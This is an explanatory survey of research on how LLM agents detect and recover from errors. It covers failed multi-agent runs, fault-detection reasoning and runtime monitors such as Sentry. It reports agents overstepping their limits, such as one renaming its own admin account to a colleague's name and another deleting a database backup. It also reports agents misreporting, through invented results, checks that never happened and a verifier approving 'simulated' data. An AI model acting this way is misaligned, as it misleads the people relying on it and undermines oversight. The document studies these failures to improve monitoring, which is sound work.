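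On simulated household tasks, this stage raised one imitation-trained model's success rate from 85.7% to 89.8%. Extra imitation training for the same number of passes through the data did not help. In one example, a model trained only by imitation repeated the same failed action until the episode ended, while a fully trained model identified the cause and corrected itself.

This is encouraging, but it is a single example. The main results measure task success, so they don't show how much the method keeps a model from repeating failed actions.

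A more relevant experiment tested whether the model could resist a bad argument. The researchers inserted a plausible but wrong reason for choosing the worse of two actions. The original model then chose the better action 2.25% of the time, while the model that had gone through the new training stage did so 50.75% of the time. An agent whose own earlier reasoning has become outdated faces a similar problem, although nobody tested that case.

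Hui and colleagues targeted repetition more directly when they trained the small model in the table above. They used another language model to edit its training examples, removing blind retries and adding checks of the current state after a change and of the final result. Training on the edited examples instead of the originals cut the average number of tool calls per task from 32.7 to 15.3 and raised the overall score from 23.1% to 25.1%. Later reinforcement learning raised the score to 27.2%. The training and test tasks came from the same automatic process, so the improvement might not carry over to other kinds of change.

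### Recovery from mistakes in ARC-AGI-3

Other evidence is more favourable to both people and models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played. They collected 144 successful runs by 64 people across 25 games, along with published runs by language models on the same games.

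The researchers looked for wrong conclusions about a game's rules, excluding guesses the player was still unsure about. They then checked whether the player later replaced each wrong conclusion. People corrected 11 of 15, and models corrected 451 of 593 in their successful runs, about three quarters in both cases. The totals don't show that people make fewer mistakes, because people say only some of what they are thinking, whereas the models left detailed written records.

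These players abandoned beliefs that didn't work. One participant thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when the game didn't respond as expected. The language models' results came from agents with extra software for storing experience, building models of the game or testing hypotheses. Such systems now score close to the maximum on the public games, so current models can learn unfamiliar rules well when those rules stay the same.

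However, the rates come only from successful runs. If players can't win a game without correcting a certain wrong belief, a study of winners would find a recovery rate of 100%, even if only half of all players corrected that belief. The rate across all runs is therefore probably lower, though the successful runs can't show by how much.

The mistakes in these games were also easier to detect than a silent change. A player who is wrong about what a block does can push it and immediately see that it does something else, and no earlier success supports the wrong belief. New levels can introduce new rules, but players can expect a change when a level starts. In the factory task, GPT-6 Sol had to question a belief about the production rate that had been correct for at least five batches before the rule changed, and that its earlier tests still seemed to confirm.

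## Failed agent runs and the engineering methods that could have caught the error

The recovery rates for ARC-AGI-3 came only from players who won. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 95 failed runs from six systems in which several language-model agents work together. In 68 of these runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7.

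### What the agents did with the evidence

Most of the runs come from Who&When, a public collection in which teams of agents answer research questions using web pages, files and code. Of these, 29 used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a coder and a terminal agent. Another 59 used CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of expert agents for each question. The remaining seven runs come from a second collection.

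For each run, an annotator identified the earliest error that contributed to the final failure, then looked for any earlier observation or message that contradicted it.

| What happened to the contradicting evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent received it and never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| Apparently no agent received it | 1 |
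| The record held no such evidence | 27 |

In one of the 19 runs, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Of the 29 runs in which a deviation was flagged, the agent that made the error or its orchestrator flagged it in 17, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in 3. There was a response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, so at least five responses came without a clear flag. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, and the agents entered a variation of the same loop. A controller would make a similar mistake if it responded to a reversed actuator by changing the size of its gain but not the sign.

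The annotator recorded an error only if it contributed to the failure, which makes it less surprising that no response succeeded. An error that the agents had fully fixed would normally not have counted. The agents did fix some errors. People had already marked a decisive mistake in every Who&When run, and in 11 of those runs the annotator chose a later one, mostly because the agents had fixed the marked mistake. The collections also leave out runs that an early correction saved. The study therefore describes how agents handle errors that ruin a run, but it can't show how often they catch errors in general.

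Few of these errors involved a correction that had stopped working. The first error was a wrong decision despite adequate information in 40 runs, an invented fact or result in 25, and a misread or overlooked observation in 10. It came from the interface to a tool in only seven runs, and from the environment in one. Half of the Who&When errors occurred within the first 18% of the run. The study is therefore better evidence that agents ignore contradictions than that they fail to notice changes.

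A separate instance of Claude, a language model, read each run in full and annotated it. Wang, Wen and colleagues have no independent human annotations to compare with its records, and it rated its confidence as high in only 38 of them. In the Who&When runs, its choice was within one step of the human-marked mistake 59% of the time, although the two labels mark slightly different things. Every run was also known to have failed when Claude annotated it, and hindsight can make a contradiction look more obvious than it was at the time.

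A text search, which doesn't depend on the annotator's judgment, found that the model provider's content filter ended 26 of the collection's 58 Magentic-One runs by rejecting a call from the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of these failures. More than half of the 29 Magentic-One runs in the main study ended with such an answer, so some of those agents may have lost the chance to use the evidence they had.

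### An agent that waited 81 turns for a reply

Wang, Wen and colleagues open with a failure in a simulated software company, which was not one of the 95 runs. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then clone the repository and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague.

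For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing cloned and the account still renamed. Two observations contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent never checked who had received the message.

This agent checked for a reply 81 times and found none, which is what a waiting agent expects each time. Comparing its predictions with the results could have caught the error only if the predictions had included a deadline, for example that Alex would answer within ten minutes.

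### How often agents miss a change in the environment

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) come closer to counting missed changes. They gave agents increasingly long tasks involving websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robot arms. A language model then assigned each of 1,995 failed runs to one of seven categories.

One category, "environment", combines disturbances, such as a server fault or an unexpected pop-up, with an agent's failure to detect whether the environment has changed. For example, a shell command may fail for lack of permission while the agent carries on as if it had worked.

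This category accounts for 17.3% of the operating-system failures and 11.3% of the website failures, or about 14% overall when weighted by the number of failed runs. The paper gives no separate figure for undetected changes. Their share could be higher than 14%, because another category includes agents that repeat a click after it has failed.

The category covers 32.5% of the Claude model's failures but, by implication, only 1 or 2% of the GPT model's, which failed more often through bad planning or lost information. It isn't clear which models these were, because the main text names Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-5-mini but an appendix caption names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. On a sample of 40 failures, the language model's labels agreed well with one person's (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two people agreed less well with each other, at 0.61. The failure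 percentages are therefore a rough guide to how often agents fail this way.

### Predicting what an action should do

Fault detection starts from a model that predicts the effect of each action, and agents can have a good one for simple commands. In one failed run that Wang, Bai and colleagues reproduce, an agent made a script executable, listed a directory and asked for the name of the current directory. All three commands returned nothing, which is normal for the first but abnormal for the other two. The agent then ran a command that should print the word "test", and again nothing appeared. Noise could not explain that result, so the residual, meaning the gap between prediction and observation, was unmistakable.

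Another agent in the same paper made a wrong prediction. It saved a list of files to disk with a command that leaves the screen empty even when it works. The agent took the empty screen to mean there were no files and answered 0.

Predictions also go out of date. Suppose someone renames columns in a sales database while an agent is writing a report from an old description of its tables. A query fails with an error if it uses a name that no longer exists, but if the old name now belongs to a different column, the query runs and returns the wrong figures. For open-ended actions, such as a web search or a question to a colleague, the agent can usually predict only the kind of answer it will get.

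### Evidence without a known noise level

An agent seldom gets a number with a known variance, like the residual in the running example. More often, it gets only a success or failure from a call. A cumulative-sum test can use such results, but only if someone knows how often the call fails when nothing is wrong.

Suppose a broken tool never works, while a healthy one fails with probability p. Each failure then adds ln(1/p) units of evidence that the tool is broken. If p is 5%, each failure adds 3.0 units, and three failures in a row pass the earlier threshold of 6.9. If the tool is a literature search that finds nothing useful 40% of the time, each failure adds only 0.9 units, and passing the threshold takes eight. Giving up after three failures suits the first tool, but an agent following that rule would often abandon the second while it was healthy, since any three searches have a 6.4%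 chance of all failing. An agent that has just started using a tool has no record from which to estimate p.

The calculation also treats the failures as independent, but whether they are depends on when they occur. An autopilot samples at regular intervals, but an agent gets new information only when it acts, and its steps may be a second or an hour apart. If a server takes two minutes to restart, three failed retries within ten seconds provide little more evidence than one.

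Waiting for a reply has a similar problem. Suppose a colleague who has received a message replies after an exponentially distributed time averaging five minutes. Twenty minutes of silence then provide 4 units of evidence that the message went astray, whether the agent checks twice or 81 times. Reaching 6.9 units would take about 35 minutes. The agent in the simulated company could have checked immediately by opening the message and reading the recipient's name.

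### Repeating an action, probing and falling back

In the running example the controller pushes at every step, and an unnecessary push does little harm because the controller corrects for it after the next measurement. Many of an agent's actions are harder to undo. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent retries, the company could pay twice. Conventional software prevents this by attaching a key that lets the payment service recognise a duplicate. But as Wang, Wen and colleagues point out, a language model composes the request afresh, so the retry may differ from the original, and a key derived from the original may not match the retry.

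Some probes are harmless, such as printing a word or reading one row of a table. Others disturb the system or test the wrong thing. Suppose an agent's updates no longer appear on a shop's website. A dry run can show that the update command starts, but not that it can still write to the server. A real test update would show whether it can, but customers would see it. An agent can also email its own test account to check that mail is going out, but a filter that blocks messages to customers might let the test through.

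Switching methods need a fallback that still works. An agent's nearest equivalent is a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state from before the error. The annotator judged that restoring one would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Restoring the agent's own state also does not undo changes to the outside world, so it would not have restored the renamed chat account. An agent can also destroy its fallback, as in Wang, Bai and colleagues' example of a database migration in which the agent deletes the backup before all the data have been transferred.

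### A monitor that shares the agent's mistake

If an agent makes an error in 10% of its tasks and a monitor misses 20% of those errors, 2% of tasks contain an undetected error. A second monitor with the same miss rate reduces this to 0.4% if the two miss errors independently, but leaves it at 2% if both miss the same ones.

Agents often shared mistakes in the failed runs. The annotator marked 44 of the 95 runs as containing incorrect verification, meaning an agent checked some work and wrongly approved it. In six of these, the original error was a corrupted handoff. For example, a CaptainAgent manager might pass its team a garbled or different question, and the team's verifier would then confirm a sound answer to the wrong question. The verifier would have needed the user's original request to notice the error.

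In another 16 runs, the error began with invented information. A verifier that reads only the final report can't tell an invented lookup from a real one, but one that also reads the log of tool calls can check whether the lookup took place. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which a verifier with the same information as the worker added little. For errors like these, giving the verifier different information probably matters more than using a different model.

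### What agents can do that an autopilot can't

Agents also have ways of detecting and diagnosing faults that most controllers lack. If a server returns "permission denied", the agent can tell from that one message that its action failed and why, without having to accumulate evidence over a long period. When a valve sticks, engineers have to infer the cause from pressures and flows.

An agent can often also inspect the state directly, so it may not have to disturb the system to tell one explanation from another. If a query returns too few customers, an agent can count the rows in the table, list its columns and run the query without its date filter. Each check tests a different explanation without altering the data.

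An agent can also describe a discrepancy in words that a person can follow. In one run reproduced by Wang, Bai and colleagues, an agent counted occurrences of the word "error" in a set of log files and wrote the counts to a results file. The file should have had seven lines, but the agent checked and found eight, so it opened the file to find out why. It had made a prediction, detected a mismatch and begun a diagnosis. But its next command counted the files in a system directory, and the extra line remained unexplained. The paper describes this command as unrelated to the task, but several of its other examples end with the same count, so the command may have been a later part of a longer assignment.

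Some of the invented results in the 95 runs were for checks that no agent had performed, so an agent's explanation is not reliable evidence by itself. A reader has to look at the tool's output to know whether a check took place.

Finally, an agent can ask for help. This is often the best response when the task is ambiguous or another attempt could do damage, provided someone is available to answer. The annotator marked 12 of the 95 runs as failures to ask for clarification.

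### Which methods would have reached the errors

For each failed run, the annotator also judged which kinds of safeguard would have had access to the error, and could list more than one.

| Safeguard | Runs within its reach | Runs where it was the most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judge that reads the evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task requirements fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
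| Rule that stops a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| Record of where each stored fact came from | 36 | 20 |

A judge ranks highest in the middle column because so many runs contained unused evidence. But "within reach" means only that the judge could have found the error. In almost all of these cases, the agents had also received the evidence and mostly did nothing with it. Wang, Wen and colleagues did not rerun any task with a safeguard in place, so the table can help choose which safeguards to test but doesn't measure how well they work.

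### Sentry and other monitors in use

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, ran agents with monitors. Sentry reads the task, the proposed action and the agent's last five cycles of reasoning, action and result. If the action's format is invalid, Sentry prompts the agent to rewrite it. If the format is valid but the agent seems to be looping, stalling or relying on something it hasn't observed, Sentry describes the problem and gives advice, including up to five lessons from earlier recoveries.

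After giving advice, Sentry examines the next ten cycles to decide whether the agent has recovered, without access to the agent's task score. It stores a new lesson only if it decides that the agent has recovered. This avoids one weakness of the failed runs, where a new plan counted as a response even if the problem remained.

The comparison included four other monitors:

- AgentGuard warns the agent when it repeats the same unproductive action three times in a row, or when too many of its actions have been invalid or made no progress.
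- Wink has a language model review the last eight steps after every five actions.
- AgentFixer checks each proposed action for faults such as repetition and allows one rewrite per step.
- AgentForesight reviews each action before it takes effect and blocks those it expects to lead to failure.

The tests used a simulated shop (WebShop), a set of simulated apps (AppWorld), real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) and recorded website tasks (Mind2Web Replay). A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, served as the agent and as every monitor that needed a language model. The table gives averages over five runs.

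| Monitor | WebShop reward, out of 1 | AppWorld checks passed | Bugs fixed | Website steps completed | Tokens relative to no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 25.6% | 20% | 42.0% | 1.00 |
| AgentGuard | 0.258 | 25.1% | 22% | 45.0% | 1.24 |
| Wink | 0.264 | 27.6% | 18% | 37.0% | 1.01 |
| AgentFixer | 0.171 | 26.7% | 22% | 68.7% | 1.33 |
| AgentForesight | 0.168 | 24.2% | 24% | 43.0% | 2.44 |
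| Sentry | 0.468 | 38.5% | 30% | 73.6% | 1.54 |

Sentry did best on all four tests, and also came first in two of the tests with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Its advantage in the shopping test came largely from getting the agent to finish. Tasks that ended in a purchase rose from 23 to 79 out of 100, but fully correct purchases rose only from 6 to 14. In the website test, the environment rejected every wrong action and returned feedback, which made errors much easier to detect than on a live site. The bug-fixing test had only 50 tasks, so the gain amounts to about five more bugs fixed.

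Sentry used 54% more tokens than the agent alone. It added 7 seconds per task in the shop and 46 on the websites, but saved 32 seconds on the software bugs and 46 in the apps, probably because agents wasted less time in loops.

### False alarms and the harm they do

AgentGuard's rule about repeated actions is the closest of these methods to a retry limit, but it only warns the agent. In one shopping task, the rule broke a loop of repeated searches. In another, the agent was choosing product options, which normally leaves the page unchanged. AgentGuard counted the unchanged page as a lack of progress and warned the agent. In response, the agent left the page, lost the selected options and bought the item without them. An unchanged page is just as likely when the selections are working as when they are failing, so it should not have counted as evidence of a fault. In the apps, AgentGuard issued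 630 warnings over 100 tasks without improving the result.

To measure the effect of Sentry's advice, Ji and colleagues took 200 points where it had intervened and continued each run twice, once with the advice and once without. Sentry classified the agent as recovered in 60.5% of cases with advice and 33.5% without. The final score was higher with advice in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101. Some of the 25 lower scores may be due to chance, because the model's output varies even from the same starting point. About a third of the agents recovered without advice, so many interventions weren't strictly necessary.

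Two members of the research team also reviewed 200 stretches of Sentry's runs, initially without knowing whether it had intervened. Their verdict on whether the agent needed help matched Sentry's decision in 86% of cases. The paper doesn't divide the other 28 cases into false alarms and missed failures. Sentry had intervened in 113 of the 200, so at most a quarter of those interventions were false alarms. This can't be converted into a false-alarm rate per step, because the sample deliberately included a large share of interventions.

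Unneeded advice made the agent perform worse. Without its check for whether the agent needed help, Sentry gave advice at every scheduled review, and the shop reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 of an agent with no monitor. The result in the apps also fell below the unmonitored level, from 25.6% to 23.7%. Even correct lessons could hurt performance at the wrong time. In a separate test, keeping all of Sentry's stored lessons permanently in the agent's context reduced the shop reward from 0.364 to 0.296.

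Giving the monitor, Sentry, more history didn't always help. When it read only the latest cycle, it intervened 165 times in the shop and the reward was 0.352. With five cycles, it intervened 227 times and the reward rose to 0.468. With fifteen, it intervened 275 times, but the reward fell to 0.384.

Sentry also shows that a monitor can be useful even if it runs on the same model as the agent. The monitor has a narrower task than the agent because it only assesses a short stretch of the run, where a loop is visible without special knowledge. A false belief from the start of a long task might be harder to catch, since the evidence could lie outside the last five cycles.

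### Simpler checks that still need their own tests

Neither Wang, Wen and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues tested a rule requiring an agent to state the expected result before each action. Such a rule could be added easily. The agent could write "this file should have seven lines", and a program could compare that with the real count and block the next action until the agent had explained any difference. This would have kept the agent from forgetting the extra line in the log-counting task. It would not help an agent whose prediction follows from a false belief, such as the one that expected to go on waiting.

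These studies also don't test strict retry limits or compulsory state checks separately. The closest results come from Woo and colleagues, who cut repeated requests to one by reformatting error messages, and Hui and colleagues, who halved the number of tool calls by editing training examples. Both groups changed several things at once, so neither result shows what a retry limit or a state check contributes alone.

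None of the four benchmarks used to test Sentry was designed to change how a tool responds partway through a task. Sentry's detector can recognise an agent that repeats a useless action, whatever the reason. But there may be no loop to recognise if every call succeeds and the agent varies its choices, as GPT-6 Sol did after the factory's hidden rule reversed. Running the same tasks with and without a silent change in a tool's responses would show how often Sentry detects the change.
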